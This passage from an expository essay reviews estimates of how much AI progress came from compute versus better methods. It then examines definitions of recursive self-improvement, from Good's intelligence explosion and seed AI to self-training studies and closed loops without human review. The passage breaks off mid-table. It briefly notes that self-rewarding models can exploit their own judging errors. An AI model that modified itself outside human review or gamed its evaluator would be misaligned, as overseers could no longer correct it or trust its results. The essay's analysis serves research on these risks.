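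The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, better methods from 2014 to 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. Together they multiplied effective compute by 22 billion, and physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

However, the 95% interval for the halving time is wide, running from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the slow end gives a gain of about 340-fold. The fast end gives about 100 million-fold, which exceeds the growth in physical compute. The comparison of 22,000 with a million therefore does not establish that compute contributed more. Ho and colleagues also warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

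They also estimated how much each factor lowered perplexity between particular models, but the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 50, better methods alone would lower it to 60, and both together would lower it to 30. If compute comes first, it removes 50 points and methods remove 20. If methods come first, they remove 40 and compute removes 30. Shapley attribution, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each factor's effect over both orders. This gives compute 40 points and methods 30, or 57% and 43% of the total fall.

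Ho and colleagues applied this rule to four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The table adds them up in pairs.

| From | To | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-2 (2019) | 75% | 25% |
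| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Ho and colleagues concluded that scale accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement. In the early 2010s, methods and scale contributed roughly equally, but by the time of GPT-2, scale accounted for three-quarters of the improvement since 2012. Faster growth in spending on compute is a more likely reason for this shift than researchers having fewer good ideas, because the rate of progress in methods did not fall when Ho and colleagues allowed it to change in 2018.

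The table cannot show which methods mattered because the formula behind it accounts for a model's date but not its architecture. Every two-year step therefore gets two years of average progress, regardless of whether a major advance such as the Transformer appeared during that time. In a separate fit with a term for the Transformer, Ho and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. A gain of 7.2 would be nearly two years of average progress.

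"Methods" here includes better selection of training text, because the fit cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. It excludes everything developers do after pre-training. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used a similar approach and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

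### The problem of who trains on more data

Ho and colleagues' formula treats all models published on the same date as equally efficient. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objected that some developers have better methods than others, and that this probably affects how much data they use. A developer with excellent methods may also have the largest dataset, and the fit then attributes to data some of the gain that came from methods. Or a developer with better methods may need less data to lead the market, and the fit then underestimates how much data helps.

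An error of the second kind would make progress in methods look too fast. Suppose a year of better methods lowers the loss by 4%. Achieving the same reduction with more data alone would take 2.8 times as much data if loss falls with data as $D^{-0.04}$, but only 12% more if it falls as $D^{-0.37}$. Ho and colleagues' exponent was about 0.04, while experiments that kept the method fixed gave about 0.37. Whitfill's first estimate was that the rate of progress might be overstated ninefold.

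If the rate is nine times too high, the gain over the same period was about threefold rather than 22,000-fold, because the rate compounds. That is hard to believe given the gains Hernandez and Brown measured directly, although those came from other tasks. Ho and colleagues attributed the small exponent to the scale of the models in their data. Their preferred fit also leaves out the floor, $E$, which the experiments behind 0.37 include. An exponent for the whole loss is naturally smaller than one for the part above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues' data law, which also has no floor, has an exponent of 0.095. Judged against that exponent, the rate would be about 2.4 times too high, and the total gain would be nearer 70-fold than 22,000-fold.

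These corrections are all rough, and Whitfill stressed that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. He did not claim to know the direction of the error. When he simulated true progress of 45% a year with a moderate correlation between data and hidden quality, the same statistical method gave estimates from 16.5% to 93%. Even so, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work with Tamay Besiroglu, called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

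Other estimates are similar to the original one, but their agreement is weak support because Whitfill's objection applies to nearly any estimate that relies on models developers chose to release. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three with halving times of six to eight months, but one is Ho and colleagues' own and another is a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ho still thinks progress is fast. His best guess is that all software improvements, including better data and post-training, cut the required compute tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

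### Methods that pay off only at scale

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing its possible sources. They trained small Transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the way the network represents word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

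The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold saving, but a model with all the changes needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Including estimates from other work for mixtures of experts, better tokenisation and better data brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure is 290 times larger than that.

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by the slope of the scaling laws. Suppose the loss above the floor is $C^{-0.08}$ for an old design and $C^{-0.10}$ for a new one, where $C$ is training compute in units that make the two equal at $C = 1$. To match an old-design run with compute $C$, the new design needs only $C^{0.8}$, so its compute-equivalent gain is

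$$\frac{C}{C^{0.8}} = C^{0.2}$$

This is 10 when $C$ is $10^5$ and 100 when $C$ is $10^{10}$. The gain measured each year will therefore rise as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

They found such a difference between the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An early Transformer design and one with later improvements had nearly the same slope, so the improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every budget they tested.

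The second change that depends on scale is the move from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. The two rules diverge as budgets grow, so the correction made little difference in 2020 and more later. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from the formulas rather than by training models.

Extended to a typical notable model of 2023, with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their estimates are:

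| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 rule to 2022 rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain 6.5 times as large, and better data or untested inventions might explain the difference.

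The experiments support the direction of this result much better than its size. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, both less than a tenth the size of the 2014 translation model, so results for larger models are extrapolations. Epoch AI noted about an earlier version of the paper that the LSTM runs stayed below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend more than 100,000-fold. Over that range, a small error in either slope causes a very large error in the estimate. The earlier version put the total gain above 20,000-fold, partly because it extended the trend to a later year and a larger compute budget.

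The comparison may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because it did better than two at the sizes they tried, but engineers who built large LSTMs stacked four or eight. They acknowledged that Transformers had benefited from years of collective tuning and that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Kaplan's rule was wrong because researchers extended a trend from small models, which is a reason for caution here too. Still, the estimate of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets is close to Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold for translation, and Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs fell behind on the later tokens of a text.

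Better data is another possible explanation for the large gains. Ho pointed out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and that their designs do not differ nearly enough to explain such a gain. Over the same period, developers replaced much of their raw web text with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data. In the comparisons they cite, most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another, but a tenfold gain is claimed for one newer dataset.

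### Differences among models from 2022 to 2025

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. It attributes any remaining differences in score to the individual models.

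Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explained about 14%, shared progress over time explained less, and 47% was specific to individual models. But at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attributed 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The share of variation that compute explains depends on how much compute varies in the sample. Most of the 809 models are modified versions of far fewer base models and count as having their base model's training compute, so compute cannot explain why two versions of the same base model score differently. The best models of 2023 and 2025, however, used vastly different amounts of compute.

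The frontier comparison is between Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after an adjustment for guessing, and GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues measured the gain in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, because a percentage score cannot keep rising at a constant rate. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the total gain of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model-specific part subtracted 1.3, meaning that GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute would suggest.

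This result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate equivalent to about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which is 5,000 times Llama 2's compute but also eight times the largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than that run, the increase over Llama 2 was at most 630-fold. With the same fitted slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase, compute would then contribute at most 2.2 of the 2.5. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimate is eight times too high. Mertens and colleagues also found that scale still dominated when they dropped the models whose compute estimates came from that source.

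Estimated shared progress was 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. But the estimated gain from the first period to the middle one was already 7.8-fold. The data therefore show one early improvement and no clear sign of another, whereas a steady halving every eight months would have produced further gains. The statistical uncertainty is wide enough that there could still have been a moderate later gain.

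Better methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold, and developers' own techniques contributed about as much as shared progress. With smaller developers included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold.

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not count the compute these models use to answer. When they added the ten reasoning models in their data, scale remained the largest factor, but its share at the frontier shrank. The reasoning models of late 2024 and 2025 achieved more than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so scale probably does not account for 80% to 90% of the progress that followed.

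### Why the split has no single answer

Better measurements would narrow these estimates but would not produce one correct percentage. The example of two designs with different slopes has no single correct percentage, even though everything in it is known exactly. The table gives the loss above the floor.

| | $C = 1$ | $C = 10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1.000 | 0.158 |
| New design | 1.000 | 0.100 |

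If researchers adopt the new design first, the loss stays at 1 until compute grows, and the added compute then lowers it to 0.1. If they increase compute first, the loss falls to 0.158, and the new design then lowers it to 0.1. On a logarithmic scale, the design accounts for 0% of the reduction in the first case and 20% in the second. Shapley attribution averages the two shares and gives 10%. That is a reasonable convention, but it does not describe what would have happened if either change had not been made.

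The same ambiguity affects the real estimates. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to measure the gain from the same inventions in two ways, over the period from 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it actually did, the gain is 21,400-fold, a doubling about every seven months. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months.

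The measured gain also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues examine mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A gain measured against an old design can therefore keep growing for years after researchers have stopped finding better designs.

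Some methods also depend on the scale of another model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Mertens and colleagues likewise count only a model's own training compute, so they count the help a small model gets from a large one as better technique.

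We can say, at least in principle, how much progress would have been lost if either budgets or methods had stayed fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a fixed budget of $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of better methods would have reduced the compute needed by perhaps a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law implies for ten years. If methods had stayed fixed instead, larger budgets would also have achieved much less. If their extrapolation holds, an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in 2023 would have done no better than a modern Transformer trained with about $4 \times 10^{18}$, roughly the compute used to train a single translation network in 2014.

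## What counts as self-improvement, and whether scaling qualifies

People chose the size of every model described so far and invented most of the methods that improved those models. But some systems of the period produced their own training data or designed other networks, and success with one model often led developers to build a larger one. Whether any of this counts as self-improvement depends on the definition, and researchers use the term for very different things.

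### Definitions since 1965

The oldest well-known definition of self-improvement involves machines that design other machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. His account doesn't require any machine to alter itself, and people could build the first one by any means, including by making a neural network very large.

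Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, coined the term "seed AI" for a different process. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes his 2007 description of an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *Seed AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, adds that the program rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It might begin with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting.

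Machine-learning researchers now use the term for something much more modest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, counts a system as self-improving if it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs. "Better" is defined by an evaluator, which can be a person, a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model. In a method called STaR, for example, a model writes out its reasoning on many questions, a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and the model trains on those attempts before trying again. The definition also covers a model that corrects a mistake in its own draft, even though the model itself doesn't change.

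The word "recursive" causes further confusion. According to a research note from METR (2026), some people use "recursive self-improvement" whenever better models help to produce better models. Others require the feedback to be strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, or to work without people. The METR researchers therefore stopped using it as a technical term. Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishes two versions, which Cunningham also quotes. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system autonomously designs its own successor, and in the "prosaic" version, AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate.

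### Three tests

The definitions of self-improvement differ on who makes the change, what changes, and whether one gain helps produce the next. These are separate tests, so a system can pass one and fail another.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of human oversight. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may select the changes while people audit the results, or the system may generate, check and apply its own changes with no human review. They call only the last a closed loop. Seed AI requires a closed loop, while STaR usually runs with people auditing the results.

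Self-improvement can change a network's weights (its parameters), its training data, the code that defines and trains it, or the hardware. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, uses a similar list: hardware, learning, code and goals. The difference matters because new weights improve one model, while better training code improves every model trained with it. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* describes a borderline case, a program that improves other programs by asking GPT-4 for several rewritten versions and keeping the best. When the researchers ran the program on itself, the new version was significantly better at improving other programs. They did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 stayed the same.

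The third test is the one that makes self-improvement recursive. According to LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an agent that only improves itself makes steady progress, while one that also improves its ability to improve gains more at each step. This describes only one possible outcome, however. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* borrows a model from nuclear physics in which each gain makes possible another that is $k$ times as large. If the first gain is 10 points, the total after $n$ rounds is

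$$10 \times (1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1})$$

With $k = 0.5$ the total never passes 20. After ten rounds it is 100 with $k = 1$ and 159 with $k = 1.1$. All three processes are recursive, since each gain produces the next, but only the last accelerates. People who reserve the term for explosive growth are therefore adding a condition on the size of $k$.

A graph of progress is not enough to decide the third test, because a gain of ten points a round could come from a loop with $k = 1$ or from engineers working on their own. The two cases differ in whether the next gain would have been smaller, or come later, without the last one.

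An improvement that fails this test can still be important. Turchin argues that a system could reach a mild form of superintelligence without recursion, by combining small gains at several levels.

### Applying the tests

Five cases from the history of scaling show how the tests come apart.

| Case | Who makes the change | What changes | Whether the gain helps to produce the next |
|---|---|---|---|
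| Ordinary training | A program that people wrote, with data they chose | Weights | Weakly |
| Building a larger model | People | Size, data and compute | By persuading people |
| Back-translation | A program that people direct | Training data, then another model's weights | Yes, if people repeat it in both directions |
| AlphaGo Zero's self-play | A program running alone | Weights | Yes, up to a limit |
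| Architecture search | A search program | The design of another network | Within the search, but not beyond it |

Ordinary training changes a network automatically, and the corrections depend on the network's own predictions. Earlier learning also helps later learning, if Sutskever was right that networks find obvious patterns first and use them to find subtler ones. But the right answers come from outside the network, usually from text that people wrote, and the training rule does not improve. If ordinary training counted as self-improvement, every trained neural network would count as self-improving, and the term would no longer distinguish among them.

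Building a larger model is less like self-improvement than it may seem. OpenAI trained GPT-3 from scratch, without using GPT-2's weights. The engineers carried over GPT-2's design and what they had learned from building it.

Back-translation is harder to classify. Rico Sennrich and colleagues proposed it for neural translation in 2015 to make use of untranslated text. To improve an English-to-French model, a developer first trains a French-to-English model and uses it to translate a large amount of French text. The English-to-French model then trains on the resulting pairs. The machine's mistakes are all in the English, so the model still learns to write French from genuine examples.

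In the basic version, one model helps train another and the process stops. A developer can continue it by using the improved English-to-French model to make better training data for the French-to-English one, then alternating between the two. The pair then passes the third test, although people choose the text and decide when to repeat the process. The gains eventually stop because the models learn from a fixed collection of human writing.

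AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example of recursion in the period. Its network suggested moves for a Go position and estimated who would win. A search program used this output to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network's own suggestions. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. With the improved network, the search chose even better moves, which became the next training data, without any person supplying games or checking moves.

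AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop changed only the network's weights. DeepMind's engineers had fixed the size of the network, the search method and the training rule, and nothing the system learned about Go could improve them. The loop also relied on the rules of Go, which determine the winner of every game with certainty. Most work outside games has no such test of success, so a developer cannot simply apply the same method to medicine or law.

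Architecture search changes the design of a network instead. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, who co-created the 2014 translation model, trained a network to write descriptions of other networks. A program built and trained each of these, and the accuracy of the result was the reward that taught the first network to propose better designs. For the *Evolved Transformer* in 2019, Le and two colleagues began with the Transformer, made random changes to its design, trained the results and kept the best as parents for the next round.

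Both searches improved as they ran, but they produced designs for recognising images or processing text, and nobody used those designs to build a better search program. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* claimed that no automatically designed method was in widespread use when the paper was published. That was too dismissive, since Hernandez and Brown credited automated search with part of the efficiency gain in image networks. Newer systems come closer to passing the third test. Chen and colleagues cite DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which discovers algorithms that developers use in the infrastructure for building AI.

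### The argument that scaling is self-improvement

Scaling as a whole might still qualify even if building one larger model does not. The case for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The success of one model led people to build a larger one.
2. Without that success, the larger model would have come later or not at all.
3. The larger model was more capable, and its success led to a still larger one.
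4. If each gain in a line of systems brings about the next gain, that line of systems is improving itself.
5. Scaling is therefore self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement at that.

The first premise is well supported for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but less so for the 2014 translation model, which had no visible effect on the growth of training compute.

The second premise is harder to establish, because compute growth barely changed pace after any single famous result. It is more plausible for the whole series of successes. If ten years of larger networks had brought no improvement, companies would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the next network.

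The third premise held through GPT-4, but probably not for GPT-5, since OpenAI seems to have trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. This shows that the sequence depends on a decision people can make differently each time, though it does not refute the argument.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which is too broad as it stands. A successful film often leads to a sequel with a bigger budget. The first film helps to cause the second, but nobody would say that the films make themselves. A studio funds the sequel because the first film succeeded, and people do all the work. Early language models influenced their successors in much the same way, because people used the models' test scores as evidence when deciding what to build.

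Engineers worked out GPT-3's size, data and training settings themselves, and GPT-2's weights contained no plan for the new model. Scaling therefore differs from the self-replication of genes, which someone could cite to argue that a model can improve itself through people. Biologists call genes self-replicating even though they are copied through the bodies of animals, but a gene contains the information that determines what its copy will be like.

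### The laboratory as the system that improves

The obvious objection to the argument is that people made every decision. One reply is that the system should include the laboratory as well as its models. A laboratory trains a model, studies it, earns money or attention from it, and uses what it has gained to train a better one. If the system is defined this way, the people who make the decisions are part of it, and the objection no longer applies.

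This reply is coherent and corresponds to Clark's "prosaic" version, but it makes self-improvement very common. By the same standard, a chip company that designs new processors on computers containing its old ones has been improving itself for decades. Yudkowsky faced a similar claim, that humanity was already improving itself. He answered that using a farming surplus to support inventors is different from rewriting one's own source code, and that people have to recognise the difference before they can argue about whether the two would behave alike.

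His answer does not show that the laboratory is the wrong system to consider. It shows that calling a laboratory self-improving says little about how its progress will go. For that, one needs to know how much of the work its models do. Ajeya Cotra has proposed three milestones that help here, which Cunningham quotes as general stages of automation:

- **Adequacy:** removing all the people would no longer bring output to a complete stop.
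- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise productivity.

In 2020, OpenAI had reached none of these. If its engineers had lost access to GPT-2 after studying it, they could still have trained GPT-3 on nearly the same schedule. Clark's version therefore hardly applies to the years from 2010 to 2020, when people improved AI by building larger models. It applies better to laboratories whose models now write much of the code, although the size of that effect is a separate question.

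### Whether seed AI fits deep learning

Seed AI would be self-improvement in the strictest sense, but some writers on AI risk forums argue that it does not fit neural networks. A seed AI has to understand its own code. A large network's abilities lie in billions of parameters that nobody designed and that do not divide neatly into parts with known purposes, so a model that could read its own weights would have little basis for choosing which ones to change. Each attempt at a better model also requires a long and expensive training run, while a conventional program can be edited and restarted in minutes.

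These writers add that returns diminish under the scaling laws. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* concludes that $k$ is below 1 for scaling alone, though it allows that a larger model might cross a threshold beyond which stronger forms of self-improvement become possible.

The best answer to the first point is that weights resemble compiled code, which programmers also rarely edit by hand. A neural network's source code is the software that defines its layout, collects its data, trains it and runs it. It is ordinary code, far shorter than the list of weights, and a model that is good at programming can work on it. A model can also write tools for itself or improve the instructions that other models receive.

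Some of the writers accept this but expect little from it, because they think better code cannot change the diminishing returns. But in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, returns diminished less steeply for the Transformer than for the LSTM, and that improvement came from new code. People also learn from far less text than language models do, which means much better learning methods must be possible, though perhaps not with current kinds of networks.

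Loss may also be the wrong measure of returns, because it measures prediction one token at a time, while research takes many steps. As with the ten-digit answers, small gains in accuracy per step compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

Scaling laws leave another gap in the estimate of $k$, which depends partly on what an improved model contributes to the next one. They predict how much compute a reduction in loss requires, but not whether the model with the lower loss helps anyone obtain the compute for the next reduction.

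Nobody has a comparable answer to the objection about training time. As long as each new generation needs a training run of weeks or months, each round of self-improvement will take at least that long, unless the improvements are to tools and instructions rather than to the model. This counts against a sudden takeoff over hours or days, but it does not rule out recursive improvement over years.

The forum argument is therefore strong against seed AI as Yudkowsky first described it. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* suggests that seed AI was his leading guess before deep learning succeeded, not a route he was certain of. The argument is much weaker against Good's definition, because a machine can design a better successor without understanding its own weights.

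### Models that train on their own outputs

Training on generated text is the form of self-improvement that researchers have tested most directly. Without any selection, there is a simple reason to expect nothing from it. In the example with "out", "home" and "away", the derivative for each word's constant was the word's probability $p$, minus 1 if the word was the correct one. If the model generates the training text itself, the word turns up with probability $p$, so the average derivative is

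$$p(p - 1) + (1 - p)p = 0$$

A model trained on its own unfiltered output learns nothing on average. Any particular sample still moves the parameters slightly in random directions, and a rare word missing from the sample becomes rarer in the model's later output. The model can improve only if something makes the training text differ from its usual output, such as a check that removes bad answers.

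In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues (2024) studied models that check their own answers. The model generates answers, rates them, keeps the ones it rates highest or gives them more weight, and trains on the result. They found that success depends largely on what they call the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much better the selected answers are than the unselected ones.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and its check accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the kept answers are right, compared with 40% of all answers, a gap of 27 points. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the kept answers would teach the model nothing about which answers are right.

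Song and colleagues tested several families of models and found that one version of the gap grows steadily with pre-training compute. This links scaling to self-improvement, since a model that people have made larger has more to gain from checking its own work. But the finding compares different models, not repeated rounds with the same model. In the example, the 18 wrong answers left after the first round are the ones the check failed to catch. If the retrained model makes the same mistakes and checks them in the same way, a second round will remove few of them, and the gains will stop unless the check improves too.

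*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested self-training with almost no checking. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether models improve or deteriorate when they train on their own text. Those that found deterioration had mostly used very small models, so this study used two versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, a model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks.

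| Model | Opening tokens from a real document | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The average fell in every round of every version. Perplexity on the original training text also got worse in 17 of the 18 cases. It improved only for the larger model after one round with no opening tokens, from 9.607 to 9.316. In a second set of measurements, the same model got slightly worse, from 10.500 to 10.603, so the improvement may not be real.

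Nakamura and colleagues also had the 7B model write three times as much text, then kept only the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Keeping the middle third left the average at 59.9, and keeping either of the others lowered it slightly. A text can have low perplexity and still be dull or false, so perplexity is a much weaker filter than checking whether an answer is right.

To rule out a fault in the training set-up, they trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text. The 7B model rose to 60.6 with the collection that OLMo-2's developers had used for the second stage of its training, while the 13B model stayed at 65.3. Even real text therefore brought the larger model no gain under these conditions, so the only evidence against generated text for that model is the decline of about a point. GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose real text over generated text in 77% to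 91% of comparisons after one round and in 83% to 98% after three, which is consistent with the generated text getting worse.

The individual declines are small but so consistent in direction that chance is unlikely to explain them. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that successful self-training works because of human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. Their experiments do not test this, because they include no successful pipeline. Chen and colleagues describe a possible counterexample, in which a model wrote better code after training on its own samples, with no checker and no other model to learn from. The researchers had adjusted the sampling and excluded unlikely tokens, so the training text differed from the model's usual output, but only by a very simple rule. How far such gains can go is unknown.

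A reliable checker does not guarantee success either. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems, with a reliable automatic reward for correct code. The model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero.

### How closed current loops are

Hardly any published work meets the strict definitions. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and how much people are involved. They found that nearly all the papers describe "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator while people audit the results. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system also changes its own standard of what counts as better, is rare in every category.

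Some training methods run without human-written tasks. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a model sets its own problems and learns by solving them. R-Zero trains two copies of one model, a Solver that learns to answer problems and a Challenger that learns to pose problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. These methods extend AlphaGo Zero's self-play to reasoning, and they work best where a program can check the answers. A study of such loops found that they collapse unless something controls which data the model trains on and ties the rewards to reality.

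Agents that rewrite their own code come closer to seed AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, changes its own software and tests whether each new version performs better. But Chen and colleagues find that such systems almost always change a single isolated component, and that they use a fixed benchmark to decide whether to keep the change.

Many loops also fail the third test. One paper in the survey examined developers who repeatedly trained a model on people's preferences. The model kept the behaviour it had learned, but the process accumulated no knowledge about how to run the next round of training. Self-rewarding models do better because the same model writes and judges the answers, so training can improve both skills. However, a model can also learn to exploit its own errors of judgement.

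The survey is limited to a sample of preprints, 74% of them posted in 2026, which one person sorted with the help of automatic rules. It also covers only what laboratories publish, so the most advanced loops inside AI companies may be more closed than any in the survey.

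## Whether larger models bring the means for still larger ones

Scaling can drive its own runaway growth only if the returns factor $k$, the size of each gain relative to the last, stays above 1. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took the idea from nuclear reactors, where $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. He said he was using the reactor as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

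The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, reached a $k$ of 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds. Doubling took two minutes because a few neutrons appear only after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same $k$, it would have taken a tenth of a second. Whether growth continues depends on $k$, but its speed also depends on the length of a round, which for AI is the time it takes to develop the next model.

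Yudkowsky describes three cases for AI. In a "fizzle", $k$ is below 1 because performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that puts a million units of work into improving itself gains $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8 units. Adding those to the next million raises the result by about 0.00001. In a "combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In an "explosion", $k$ is far above 1 because an AI can reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains. He did not expect anyone to calculate $k$ precisely.

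### What scaling laws leave out

The forum post *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* argues that $k$ is below 1 for scaling alone because the scaling laws show diminishing returns. The exponents in these laws stay nearly constant over many orders of magnitude, so the post argues that a sudden jump in $k$ around the human level is unlikely.

But scaling can continue despite diminishing returns in loss. Suppose developers increase compute tenfold with every new model, forever. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula, the part of the loss that training can remove falls by about a third each time, from 1 to 0.66, then 0.44, then 0.29. Each reduction is about two-thirds of the one before, so $k$ measured in loss is 0.66, even though compute still grows tenfold per model.

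Whether developers can keep that up depends on how much compute a lower loss lets them obtain. Scaling laws do not cover this relationship, and the post's author concedes that it is the main uncertainty. Halving the removable loss takes about 50 times the compute. The diminishing returns are offset if a model with half the removable loss brings its developer 50 times the compute for the next one, but not if it brings only ten times as much.

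### A model of the loop

A simple formula makes the missing link explicit. If generation $n$ uses training compute $C_n$, let the compute available for the next generation be

$$C_{n+1} = b\,C_n^{\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ describes how strongly the next budget responds to the last model, so doubling $C_n$ multiplies the next budget by $2^{\rho}$. The factor $b$ covers everything else, such as the price of chips. The table starts from one unit of compute with $b = 10$.

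| Generation | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
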